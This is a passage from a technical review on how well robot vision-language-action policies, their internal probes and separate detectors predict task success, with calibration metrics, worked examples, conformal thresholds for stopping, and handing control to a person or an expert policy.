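| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| π0 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Position of the robot's own arm | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Share of the attempt completed | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Name of the task | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The probes on π0.5 and OpenVLA clearly pick up more than the task's name or the passage of time. But the general image models do nearly as well, and neither contains a robot policy. Much of the signal must therefore be visible in the picture, for instance when a bowl is already close to the plate.

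In a stricter test, Zhang and colleagues compared frames from the same task and time step whose targets differed by at least 0.20. The main π0.5 probe gave the higher score to the frame with the higher target in 94.2% of 4,605 pairs. Ten probes with different random seeds and layers averaged 92.2%. Accuracy fell to about 50% when the researchers randomly swapped which frame in each pair counted as better.

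This rules out task identity and elapsed time as explanations, but a probe that only measures progress could still do well. At step 100, one robot may be about to set the plate down while another dropped it long ago. Both frames in a pair can also come from successful attempts. A success with 10 steps left has a target of 0.90 and one with 60 steps left has a target of 0.55, so ordering them correctly requires judging which robot is closer to finishing, not which is more likely to succeed.

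A success estimate should fall when the image stays the same but the instruction names a different goal. The main π0.5 probe scored the original instruction higher in only 53.7% of pairs, and two other probes scored it lower on average. The probes' scores seem to depend mostly on how the scene looks rather than on the instruction. This could also explain why the probes transfer badly to some new tasks. On RobotWin, another simulated benchmark, the $R^2$ for π0.5's vision features was 0.87 on familiar tasks and −0.85 on unfamiliar ones, much worse than always predicting the average.

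### Choosing movements with the probe

Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to choose π0.5's actions. At each decision, the policy generated 16 plans. The simulator tried the first five movements of each plan and then returned to its saved state. If any plans completed the task in these trials, the selector chose the successful plan with the highest probe score. Otherwise, it chose the plan with the highest sum of standardised simulator reward and standardised probe score. The table compares this method with executing the policy's default plan and with choosing one of the 16 plans at random.

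| Task | Default plan | Random plan | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a plate | 26.7% | 33.7% | 44.3% |
| Putting a bottle on the wine rack | 35.7% | 36.0% | 44.0% |
| Opening the middle drawer | 38.7% | 37.3% | 39.3% |

On the plate task, 7 points of the nearly 18-point gain came from choosing at random instead of following the default plan. The selector's advantage over random choice was statistically clear for the plate (p = 0.003) and somewhat less so for the wine rack (p = 0.026), but the selector did not noticeably help with the drawer. Across all three tasks combined, the advantage was borderline (p = 0.061). The researchers chose tasks on which π0.5 often failed, because a selector cannot help much on tasks that the policy almost always completes.

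These gains cannot be attributed entirely to the probe, because the selector also used the simulator's success check and reward, and none of the main comparisons used those signals without the probe. The success check matters only when a task is within five movements of completion, so the probe probably contributed something. The procedure cannot run on a physical robot, which cannot try 16 movements and undo them. Even in simulation, it took more than twenty times as long as executing the default plan.

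### Before the point of no return

A failure warning is of little use to an operator once the robot can no longer recover. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, tested whether a warning can come earlier. They recorded 500 attempts by OpenVLA at ten long LIBERO tasks, 51.6% of them successful, and kept 95 for testing. They trained a logistic regression to predict the final outcome from OpenVLA's activations, averaged over the last 40 steps.

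They also trained the regression on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a small number of active features, here at most 64 of 2,048. The hope is that a single feature will correspond to something a person can recognise. Over all test frames, the regression had an AUROC of 0.80 on the raw activations and 0.81 on the sparse features. In the first 80 steps, its AUROC was about 0.68 on both.

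To find out when a failure became unavoidable, the researchers restored saved simulator states from the failed attempts and let the policy continue from each one, usually four times, with randomly sampled movements. The point of no return is the moment after which the estimated chance of recovery stays at or below 10%. Before that point, the sparse features separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.71 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.79). An alarm set at a predicted failure probability of 0.5 caught 88% of failures before the point of no return, but it went off in 64% of successful attempts. At a threshold of 0.9, it caught 33% of failures in time and went off in 14% of successes.

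These early results could come largely from recognising the task. OpenVLA's success rate was 12% on putting two moka pots on a stove and 80% on placing a book in a caddy. Scoring each attempt by its task's success rate alone would give an AUROC of 0.70 over the 500 attempts. The comparison is rough, because the early-warning test used only 25 of the failures, but 0.68 and 0.71 are too close to 0.70 to show that the activations distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. The test attempts also came from the same ten tasks as the training data.

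Rogers and colleagues read the activations at layer 0, the start of OpenVLA's language model, and averaged them over the image positions. Activations this early are still close to the vision encoder's output, so they are unlikely to contain any self-assessment by the policy.

Some sparse features correspond to recognisable problems in the robot's behaviour. Of the 30 attempts in which feature 480 was most active, 29 failed, and they came from four tasks. The feature became active when the robot stood almost still beside the object it was supposed to move. A person watching the video would also notice this, though perhaps not as early.

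### What other detectors need, and how they transfer

Performance on unseen tasks matters more than on familiar ones, because an operator who gives a robot a new task has no recorded attempts at it. The detectors in the table all read internal states but need different amounts of labelling.

| Detector | What it reads | Labels it needs | Results on new tasks or conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Final layer of the VLA | Success or failure of each attempt | Average AUROC of 0.78 on unseen tasks |
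| VLA-TuG | One backbone layer of π0.5 or GR00T N1.7 | Outcome, start of the failure, kind of failure | Early detection up to 30% better than the strongest learned baseline on unseen tasks |
| VLAConf | Averaged image and language states, with the arm's position | Successful demonstrations and a few labelled attempts | Better than the alternatives on shifted versions of LIBERO |

*SAFE* describes a small network trained on successful and failed attempts at several tasks. On the three of ten LIBERO tasks kept out of training, the better of two versions for each policy had an AUROC of 0.73 for OpenVLA, 0.84 for π0-FAST and 0.73 for π0. The π0 result is at odds with the very low $R^2$ that Zhang and colleagues found, but they probed its vision encoder and VLM, whereas SAFE reads the last layer before π0 generates its movement. The information may be easier to extract from that layer.

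SAFE's AUROC is based on the highest score during each attempt, including the time after something has gone wrong. In one π0-FAST attempt, the internal states entered the region typical of failures only after the robot had dropped a pot. The AUROC therefore reflects both recognizing failures that have already happened and predicting future ones. The real-robot tests included 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, so knowing which task the robot was doing gave no advantage. SAFE still ranked attempts better than the baselines in these tests.

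Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, try to make their VLA-TuG detector forecast failures by training it only on the part of a failed attempt before the failure begins. They reason that later steps would teach it to recognize an attempt that has already failed rather than one that is about to fail. This takes more labelling, because someone has to mark when each failure began and what kind it was. Their data set has 3,180 annotated attempts. The detector also predicts the kind of failure, such as a missed grasp or a lack of progress. A stated estimate could in principle include the same information.

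*VLAConf* describes a method that needs fewer failures because it first learns which states are familiar. Each step of a successful demonstration gets a random list of +1s and −1s, and a small network learns to predict that list from the VLA's internal state. If a state occurs only once, the network can reproduce its list. If it occurs many times with different lists, the best prediction is their average, which is close to zero. After $n$ occurrences, the expected squared size of each predicted number is

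$$\mathbb{E}\left[q^2\right] = \frac{1}{n}$$

so a state that has occurred 4 times gives 0.25 and one that has occurred 100 times gives 0.01. A large output marks an unfamiliar state, and a simple curve fitted to a few labelled attempts converts it into a probability of success. The method assumes that familiar states tend to lead to success, and it would therefore give a low estimate to an unusual but perfectly safe grasp.

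Temporal-difference calibration changes the training target. It uses the fact that the true chance of success now equals the average chance at the next step:

$$p_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\,p_{t+1} \mid \ell, o_{\le t}\right]$$

Training moves each estimate $c_t$ towards the next one and the last estimate towards the outcome $Y$:

$$\mathcal{L} = (c_T - Y)^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \bigl(c_t - \text{sg}(c_{t+1})\bigr)^2$$

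This method needs only outcome labels. Suppose an attempt passes through a state from which 70% of attempts succeed, and then fails. Ordinary training gives the earlier steps a target of 0, but this method gives them a target of about 0.7, which is less noisy. The risk is that an error in a later estimate spreads to earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues used final outcomes partly to avoid this instability. The method does not change the internal states that the probe reads, so there is no particular reason to expect it to solve the problem of unseen tasks.

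### When answers and movements disagree

Even if a policy's internal states contain a useful signal, its words may not reflect it. Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, measured how often a VLA's answers match its behaviour. During attempts at LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of LIBERO with changed instructions, objects and positions, they asked each model whether the gripper should next move left, right, up, down, forward or backward. They compared the answer with the main direction in which the policy moved the gripper, then correlated each attempt's share of matching answers with whether the attempt succeeded.

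| Model | Tasks completed | Answers matching the movement | Correlation with success |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter (robot data only) | 61.0% | 16.8% | −0.03 |
| Co-training with knowledge insulation | 48.5% | 14.3% | +0.10 |
| MolmoAct | 53.5% | 13.2% | −0.18 |
| Anchor-Align | 71.9% | 78.4% | +0.51 |

With six options, random answers would match about 17% of the time, so the first three models' answers were practically unrelated to what the robot did. This is notable for the co-trained model because co-training is supposed to protect language ability. But that model uses the researchers' own version of knowledge insulation and a backbone with only half a billion parameters, so the result may not hold for Physical Intelligence's much larger models.

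The disagreement is unsurprising given how such models learn. In co-training, the language head learns from photographs with questions and the action head learns from robot scenes with movements. The two share a backbone, but the loss never penalises the model for answering "left" and moving right in the same scene. The model also processes a question and a command as separate prompts, so the internal states behind the answer differ from those behind the movement. When asked for its chance of success, the model may therefore not use the computation that will control the arm.

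In one of the real-robot tests, a VLA trained only to pick up a green mug was told to pick up a pink one, and it took the green mug in 90% of trials. A language head that still recognised colours could mislead an operator in this case, because it could correctly say that the pink mug was within easy reach and give a high chance of success while the arm went for the green one.

Dalal and colleagues' own method, Anchor-Align, adds two losses to the usual training on demonstrations. One keeps the backbone's internal states close to those of a frozen copy of the original VLM. The other trains the model to predict, from the same image, a word for the direction of each demonstrated movement. The extra losses helped only when the words matched the movements. When the six direction words were shuffled, so that "forward" always stood for a movement to the right, for example, success on LIBERO-PRO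 was 61.4%, about the same as without the extra losses.

Some evidence also suggests that the direction was already present inside the ordinary model. A linear probe on VLA-Adapter's last internal state before the movement identified the demonstrated direction in 86.0% of cases, although the model's answers in words were no better than guessing. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two tests used different scenes and the probe's accuracy fell to 21.4% on a new set of tasks. It is consistent with the earlier findings that some information survives in a VLA's inner layers but fades before the output.

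The correlation of +0.51 means that agreement accounts for about a quarter of the variation in success between attempts. It does not show that agreement caused the successes, since a robot in an unfamiliar scene may both move and answer oddly. An answer and a movement also count as agreeing when both are wrong. Most importantly, the question was about the direction of the next movement. Anchor-Align learned to answer such questions from direction labels in its training data, but it had no outcome labels from which to learn its chance of success.

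### Three readers of the same attempts

The missing experiment, training a VLA on the outcomes of its own attempts, could also show whether its stated estimates draw on its internal states. That requires comparing three predictions of success for the same attempts: the policy's stated estimate, the prediction of a second model trained on the same videos and labels (ideally the policy's original backbone), and the prediction of a probe on the policy's internal states. All three must be based on the same information up to the same moment, which should come before the outcome is settled.

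| Ranking by AUROC within each task | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Probe above the policy's words; words level with the second model | The policy holds information that its words do not carry |
| Words level with the probe; both above the second model | The words draw on something specific to the policy |
| Second model level with the probe or above it | The signal is visible in the video, and a separate judge would do as well |
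| Words below the second model; second model level with the probe | Robot training damaged the policy's ability to answer |
| Words above the probe | The probe is too simple or reads the wrong layer |

Within-task scores are essential because a probe that recognises only the task can reach an AUROC of 0.70 on a pooled set like that of Rogers and colleagues. The differences to detect are probably small. With 250 successes and 250 failures, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.02, so a gap of 0.03 between two readers could easily be due to chance. Scoring all readers on the same attempts reduces the noise, but a convincing result would still need more attempts than most VLA studies have collected.

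The number of labelled attempts used for training matters too. For a fixed policy, the internal state $h_t$ is computed from the instruction and the camera images, so it cannot contain more information about the outcome than they do:

$$I(Y; h_t) \le I(Y; \ell, o_{\le t})$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. (The random noise from which a flow-matching expert starts is a small exception, because the camera does not show it.) A second model with unlimited labelled attempts could therefore match any probe. The policy's states may still have an advantage if they make the answer easier to learn from a few hundred attempts. Training all three readers on, say, 100, 300 and 1,000 attempts would show whether the gap closes.

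Zhang and colleagues' probes found only a small gap between general image models and VLAs, which suggests that the second reader would do nearly as well as the third, at least for a target that depends so much on visible progress.

Researchers have run similar tests on language models. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and another, using the same kind of data, to predict the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did. It still predicted itself well after the researchers changed its behaviour. This would be useful in a robot model, whose success rate changes with every round of fine-tuning. But the advantage appeared only on simple tasks. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald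 (2025) did not train models for self-prediction. They found no evidence that a model's answers about grammar and word choice reflected its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model.

These studies point to a problem with the three-reader test. If the policy's backbone happens to be a stronger model than the second reader, its estimates may be better without any self-knowledge. The remedy is to use two policies, A and B, and have each learn to predict both its own attempts and the other's. Let $S_{ij}$ be the AUROC of model $i$ on the attempts of policy $j$. The average advantage of predicting oneself is

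$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(S_{AA} + S_{BB}) - (S_{AB} + S_{BA})\bigr]$$

Suppose that A scores 0.80 on its own attempts and 0.76 on B's, while B scores 0.74 on its own and 0.72 on A's. A beats B by 0.08 on A's attempts but also by 0.02 on B's, so $D$ is only 0.03. Comparing them on A's attempts alone would overstate the evidence for self-knowledge.

A robot's success is also harder to predict than a language model's next answer. The answer depends only on the model, but whether the gripper holds the tin also depends on friction and the tin's weight and exact position. Even a policy that could predict its own movements perfectly would have to learn about these factors from outcomes, as any other model would.

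## Testing a stated estimate and using it to stop or ask for help

Before acting on a success estimate, an operator needs to know how well it predicts the outcome of new attempts. The same test works whether the estimate comes from a probe, a second model or the policy's own words, but a stated estimate needs some extra checks because a model can answer in an unusable form.

### Setting up the test

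The policy, including its weights, camera positions and time limit, has to stay the same throughout the test, and so does the wording of the question. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), the best of three prompts got a readable number from SmolVLM on only one of five trial questions, while a prompt with worked examples got a readable number from Qwen2-VL on all five. Because wording matters this much, a tester who tries several prompts on the test attempts and reports the best one will make the estimates look better than they are. The tester should choose the prompt on one group of attempts, fit any corrections and thresholds on another, and keep the rest for the test.

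Each task should be in only one of these groups. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a linear probe to recognise the last steps before a failure when a black rectangle covered part of the camera image. Its AUROC on failed attempts was 0.972. The training and test runs shared tasks, starting positions and random seed, so Mahato and Ren do not claim that the probe would predict failures in new attempts. When they shifted the image sideways instead of covering it, the AUROC fell to 0.689.

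During testing, the robot should finish every attempt, however low the estimate, because nobody can tell whether a halted attempt would have succeeded. The tester should record estimates at fixed times, such as at the first image and every five seconds after it. *VLAConf* instead reports its main results for estimates made during execution at the halfway point of each attempt. For a successful attempt, this is half the time to completion, which is known only after the attempt ends.

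The test should also include scenes that differ from those used for calibration. The changes must make some attempts fail, but not all. In Mahato and Ren's tests, the black rectangle cut OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%. A change of colours produced no failures in 100 attempts, so they could not compute an AUROC. (This result is odd, because the policy failed 43 of 100 attempts with unaltered images.) The estimates for changed scenes should be scored both before and after recalibration. VLAConf's calibration was refitted for every set of changed scenes, so its good results there do not show how accurate its estimates would be in a new kitchen before recalibration.

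Some replies will contain no number. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), a study of VLMs answering questions about images, 4 to 11% of confidence replies had no number, typically because the model wrote something like "somewhat confident". The study left these replies out of its analysis of stated confidence. Doing the same for a robot model could make its estimates look better than they are if it becomes vague when the scene is difficult. It is safer to decide before the test that every reply without a readable number counts as a request for help.

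### What the estimate has to beat

The simplest baseline for a stated estimate is a constant guess equal to the policy's success rate on the calibration attempts. For familiar tasks, each task's own success rate is a stronger baseline, but it is not available for a task the policy has never tried.

Elapsed time alone can also predict failure. If nearly all successes finish within 30 seconds, an attempt still running after 40 seconds will probably fail. The last comparison is with a signal that uses no words, such as a probe or the probabilities of the action tokens.

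The table compares VLAConf with three other estimates for π0.5, averaged over three LIBERO task sets. DeepSVDD learns what successful demonstrations look like and flags states that differ from them.

| Estimate | ECE | Brier score | AUROC for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant success rate | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| DeepSVDD | 0.057 | 0.096 | 0.571 |
| Linear probe trained on outcomes | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
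| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

ECE alone would favour the constant guess, while VLAConf, with the worst ECE, is the most useful of the four.

On a physical arm, the constant guess was harder to beat. For placing a cup, which the policy did in 48 of 50 attempts, VLAConf's Brier score was 0.053, while always answering 96% would have scored 0.038. VLAConf scored 0.155 against 0.153 for the constant on putting a toy duck in a cooker (43 of 53 successes), and 0.271 against 0.250 on folding a towel (24 of 48). The constants have a small advantage because each is the success rate of the same attempts it is scored on. Even so, these trials give no evidence that VLAConf's estimates were more informative than each task's success rate.

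### A worked example

Suppose a policy makes 100 attempts and succeeds in 60. Before each attempt, the model outputs an estimated chance of success of either 90% or 30%.

| Stated estimate | Attempts | Successes | Observed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80 | 56 | 70% |
| 30% | 20 | 4 | 20% |

The estimates are 20 points too high in the large group and 10 points too high in the small one, so

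$$\text{ECE} = 0.8 \times 0.20 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.18$$

The Brier score adds up the squared errors of the four kinds of attempt:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{56(0.1)^2 + 24(0.9)^2 + 4(0.7)^2 + 16(0.3)^2}{100} = 0.234$$

Always answering 60% would score 0.24. The model's advantage of 0.006 is much smaller than its standard error of about 0.03, so on this measure the model is not clearly better than a constant guess.

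For the AUROC, there are 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher estimate in 56 × 16 = 896 pairs, and the two are tied in 56 × 24 + 4 × 16 = 1,408 pairs, which count half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{896 + 704}{2400} \approx 0.667$$

The model therefore separates successes from failures to some extent, but its overconfidence hides this in the Brier score. Replacing 90% with 70% and 30% with 20% lowers the Brier score to 0.20 and leaves the AUROC at 0.667. In a real test, the two corrected numbers would have to come from earlier attempts, because taking them from the same 100 attempts, as here, makes the corrected score look slightly too good.

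What the correction is worth depends on the cost of failure. Let a call for help cost 1 unit and a failure cost $F$ units, and assume that help always saves the attempt. Calling for help is cheaper whenever

$$p < 1 - \frac{1}{F}$$

If a failure costs 5 units and a call for help costs 1, the operator should call for help when the chance of success is below 80%. An operator who believed the stated 90% would let 80 attempts run, of which 24 would fail, and call for help with the other 20, for a total cost of 24 × 5 + 20 = 140 units. The corrected estimates are both below 80%, so an operator using them would call for help every time, at a cost of 100 units. The constant guess of 60% leads to the same decision, so the model's ranking adds nothing here. If a failure costs 2.5 units, the threshold is 60%, and the ranking does help. Calling for help with only the 20 doubtful attempts costs 80 units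 in total, while always or never calling costs 100.

The example leaves out which task each attempt belonged to. If all 20 low estimates were for folding a cloth, a list of each task's success rate would do at least as well as the corrected model.

### How stated estimates go wrong

| Fault | How it shows in the test |
|---|---|
| The model nearly always says yes | Average estimate far above the success rate, and about the same for successes and failures |
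| The model recognises the task and does not judge the attempt | Good AUROC over all tasks, about 0.5 within each task, and no gain over the tasks' success rates |
| The model repeats a few round numbers | Few distinct values and many ties, so small changes to a threshold have no effect or a very large one |
| The warning comes too late | Good AUROC near the end of attempts, but estimates that fall only after the mishap |

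*How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tests small VLMs on images with simulated fog and murky water, and its results show two of these faults. When visibility in fog fell from 7.8 to 1.95 metres, Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy on a question with four options dropped from 38% to about 25%, which is chance. Its average stated confidence was 0.90 at both distances and in murky water, so it probably wrote the same number almost every time. In the thickest fog, two other wordings of the question gave averages of 0.73 and 0.96. The model abstained in 93% of cases when the option to abstain named the reason, and in 64% when the option was just "I don't know". Offering a robot model an answer such as "the view is blocked" may therefore reveal more than asking for a percentage.

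Yang and colleagues found a fault in VLMs that resembles recognising the task. When they replaced a model's answer with a different one and kept the question, the distribution of its confidence barely changed in 58 to 72% of cases, and in 78 to 89% for the version trained for better calibration. A confidence that does not depend on the answer can only reflect the question. A robot model with this fault would give the same estimate for an upright glass and one lying on its side if the instruction was the same.

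Late warnings need a measure of their own. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, use a penalised detection time. For a failed attempt whose length is scaled to 1, the time counts as

$$\text{PDT} = \begin{cases} t & \text{if the first warning comes at time } t < 1 \\ 1 & \text{if there is no warning} \end{cases}$$

If a detector warns at 0.2 in one failed attempt and at 0.5 in another, and misses a third, the miss counts as 1 and its average detection time is (0.2 + 0.5 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.57. Because a detector that always warns immediately would get 0, Seligmann and colleagues plot detection time against the share of warnings that are correct.

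Their measure doesn't require anyone to mark when each failure began, a time they consider arbitrary when a policy can retry. But it also gives credit for a warning that comes after the glass has broken, as long as time remains. Podolinsky and colleagues count a warning as timely only if it comes by the marked failure time, and *FailureSpot* (2026) also compares detections with marked failure times. For a stated estimate, the most useful figure may be the share of failures with a warning at least a few seconds before the marked time, because a person needs time to react.

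Seligmann and colleagues' own detector looks for unusual internal states and for successive plans that contradict each other. They point out that it can miss a policy that confidently stops or ignores the instruction, and they suggest combining it with a VLM. A stated estimate could add the most in these cases, so the test should score these cases separately.

### Limiting false stops

An operator may not know how bad a failure would be but may still want to limit how often the robot stops needlessly. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting thresholds from past data, can keep needless stops within that limit without requiring calibrated estimates.

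Suppose that the operator has recorded the estimates for 99 successful attempts. The rule is to sort them and stop a new attempt if its estimate is below the 10th smallest. If the new attempt is one that would succeed, its estimate is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It falls below the 10th smallest of the old estimates only if it takes one of the ten lowest places, which happens 10% of the time. In general, with $n$ past successes and a limit of $\alpha$ on false stops, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest estimate, with

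$$k = \lfloor \alpha (n+1) \rfloor, \qquad P\bigl(c_{\text{new}} < c_{(k)} \mid Y = 1\bigr) \le \frac{k}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

A limit of 10% needs at least nine past successes, because $k$ is zero with fewer. The rule uses only successes, which suits robots whose failures are rare or dangerous. According to *VLA-Scope* (2026), two existing failure detectors, FIPER and FAIL-Detect, also set their thresholds on successful attempts.

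The argument requires old and new successes to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This fails if someone fine-tunes the policy again, moves the camera or gives the robot a new kind of task. The 10% rate of false stops is also an average over possible sets of past attempts. For any particular 99 successes, the true rate typically differs from 10% by about three percentage points.

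The guarantee still holds when estimates are tied, as long as the robot stops only when the estimate is strictly below the threshold, but ties can make the rule useless. In the worked example, 56 of the 60 successes had an estimate of 90% and four had 30%. With a limit of 10%, $k$ is 6 and the threshold is 90%, so the rule stops every attempt rated 30%, which is 4 of the 60 successes and 16 of the 40 failures. With a limit of 5%, $k$ is 3 and the threshold is 30%, so the robot never stops because no estimate is lower. Averaging the possible numbers, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, rarely produces exactly the same estimate twice, so it would allow thresholds in between.

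The guarantee doesn't cover failures. Random estimates would satisfy it, and the rule would then stop 10% of the failures along with 10% of the successes. Even with a good model, most stops can be needless if the policy rarely fails. If the policy succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts, the rule stops about nine of the successes. If it also catches half of the ten failures, about nine of its 14 stops are needless.

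An operator who checks the estimate repeatedly also needs a different threshold. If each of ten independent checks may halt 10% of successful attempts, together they would halt 65%. The operator can avoid this by applying the rule to the lowest estimate across all the checks in each past success. Mahato and Ren, for example, set their threshold at the 95th percentile of the probe's scores for individual steps. With unaltered images, warnings were active in less than 3% of steps, but there were 3.32 separate warnings per attempt. They call their threshold a calibration rule, not a safety guarantee, because steps within an attempt depend on one another and the scenes may change.

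Using the rule also changes the data needed to update it later. Once the robot stops at low estimates, it records successes only on attempts with high estimates. A threshold recalculated from these successes would be higher, and it would rise again with every update. Where a failure would do no harm, the operator can avoid this by letting a random share of the low-estimate attempts continue.

### Choosing between acting, asking and retraining

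A robot's estimate may be low because the instruction is ambiguous, in which case a short question is enough, or because the policy cannot do the task. The estimate alone does not show which kind of help the robot needs. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a system called Uncertainty-aware Policy Steering that separates these cases.

The policy proposes ten sequences of movements. A world model predicts what each would lead to, and a VLM describes each predicted outcome in a sentence, such as "Robot inserts the block into the back right hole." Another VLM receives the distinct descriptions as a multiple-choice question, along with the option "none of the above", and gives each option a probability of being what the user wants. Because the options come from the policy's proposals, the answer depends on what this policy can do.

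Conformal prediction then determines which options are plausible. The calibration data are 80 combinations of a scene and an instruction, with the correct options marked by a person. For each one, the system finds the lowest probability that the VLM gave to any correct option at any stage of the task, and subtracts it from 1. With a target of 85%, the limit $\hat q$ is the 69th smallest of the 80 results, and a new option counts as plausible if

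$$1 - P(\text{option}) \le \hat q$$

If exactly one movement is plausible, the robot carries it out. If several options are plausible, it asks the user. If only "none of the above" is plausible, a person takes over the arm, and a small additional network learns from the corrections.

The paper illustrates this with a block and several holes. For "Put the block in the hole in the back left corner", the VLM gives that hole a probability of 0.83, and the robot acts. For "Put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", the left and right holes get 0.42 and 0.39, so the robot asks which one. When the instruction is for the front left hole, which none of the proposals reaches, the VLM gives "none of the above" a probability of 0.87.

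Asking the VLM directly for a number between 0 and 1 for each option worked poorly. The VLM was often overconfident, and when it reasoned step by step first, it treated so many instructions as ambiguous that the robot asked for help nearly every time. Yuan and colleagues did better by having the VLM list what the user might mean, estimate how likely each meaning is, and judge the options separately for each meaning.

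The table shows success rates (%) over 20 trials per cell. "VLM without calibration" is Forewarn, an earlier system in which the VLM simply picks an option.

| Task | Instruction | Policy alone | VLM without calibration | With questions | With questions and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut on peg (simulated) | Clear | 45 | 65 | 60 | 70 |
| Nut on peg (simulated) | Ambiguous | 25 | 25 | 55 | 65 |
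| Cup in bin (real arm) | Clear | 35 | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| Cup in bin (real arm) | Ambiguous | 35 | 50 | 65 | 80 |
| Block in hole (real arm) | Clear | 30 | 65 | 70 | 75 |
| Block in hole (real arm) | Ambiguous | 30 | 40 | 55 | 70 |

The questions helped most where the instruction was ambiguous. Each trial counts for five percentage points, so the small differences for clear instructions mean little. The system also needed less human effort than two other ways of collecting corrections. In the cup task, people intervened in 6% of steps, compared with 10% when they decided for themselves whether to step in and 16% when the robot asked for help if several copies of its policy disagreed.

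Yuan and colleagues take the average of 85% for the cup task as support for their theorem. But the theorem guarantees only that the plausible options include all the correct ones at least 85% of the time, assuming that the world model's predictions and the descriptions are accurate. It doesn't guarantee that a correctly chosen movement will succeed. The averages for the other two tasks were lower, about 68% and 73%, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of simulating precise contact. They also drew the test instructions from the same list as the calibration instructions, according to the appendix of the version of *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* with full proofs. This makes the exchangeability assumption easy to satisfy, but leaves open how the system would handle new kinds of request. The VLM also needs recalibrating after retraining changes the policy.

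### Handing over to an expert

In VLAConf's handover experiment, a robot controlled by π0.5 made 300 attempts at the ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal. When the confidence estimate fell low enough, a frozen expert policy, rather than a person, took over for up to four stretches of movement and then returned control. The table compares ways of choosing when to hand over, with handovers limited to about one attempt in ten.

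| What triggers the handover | Attempts with a handover | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 88.7% |
| Random choice | 9% | 89.7% |
| Task's success rate | 10% | 89.7% |
| Linear probe trained on outcomes | 10% | 90.7% |
| Fixed time | 9% | 91.0% |
| DeepSVDD | 10% | 93.0% |
| VLAConf | 10% | 94.7% |
| Every attempt | 100% | 92.3% |

π0.5 failed 34 times without help and 16 times with 30 handovers chosen by VLAConf. The 95% intervals for the success rates do not overlap (85.3 to 91.7% without help and 92.3 to 97.0% with VLAConf), but VLAConf's interval overlaps with those of DeepSVDD and the fixed time.

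More handovers did not produce more successes, even though the expert was clearly the better policy, completing 97.7% of tasks on its own. VLAConf's success rate was 94.3% when it handed over in 20% of attempts and 92.0% when it handed over in 30%. The fixed-time rule reached 94.0% with handovers in 27% of attempts. One possible explanation is that a brief takeover in an attempt that was going well leaves π0.5 in an unfamiliar position, but these differences could also be chance.

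The experiment does not show how the trigger would work on a robot in use, which has to decide during the attempt with a threshold set beforehand. The researchers instead ran π0.5 without help, ranked the complete runs by their highest risk at any moment, and selected exactly 10% of them. The same experiment could test a stated estimate by asking π0.5 or its original backbone for the chance of success at fixed times and handing over when the answer falls below a conformal threshold. The estimate should outperform a rule that makes the same number of handovers at a fixed time, because that rule needs neither a model nor labelled failures.
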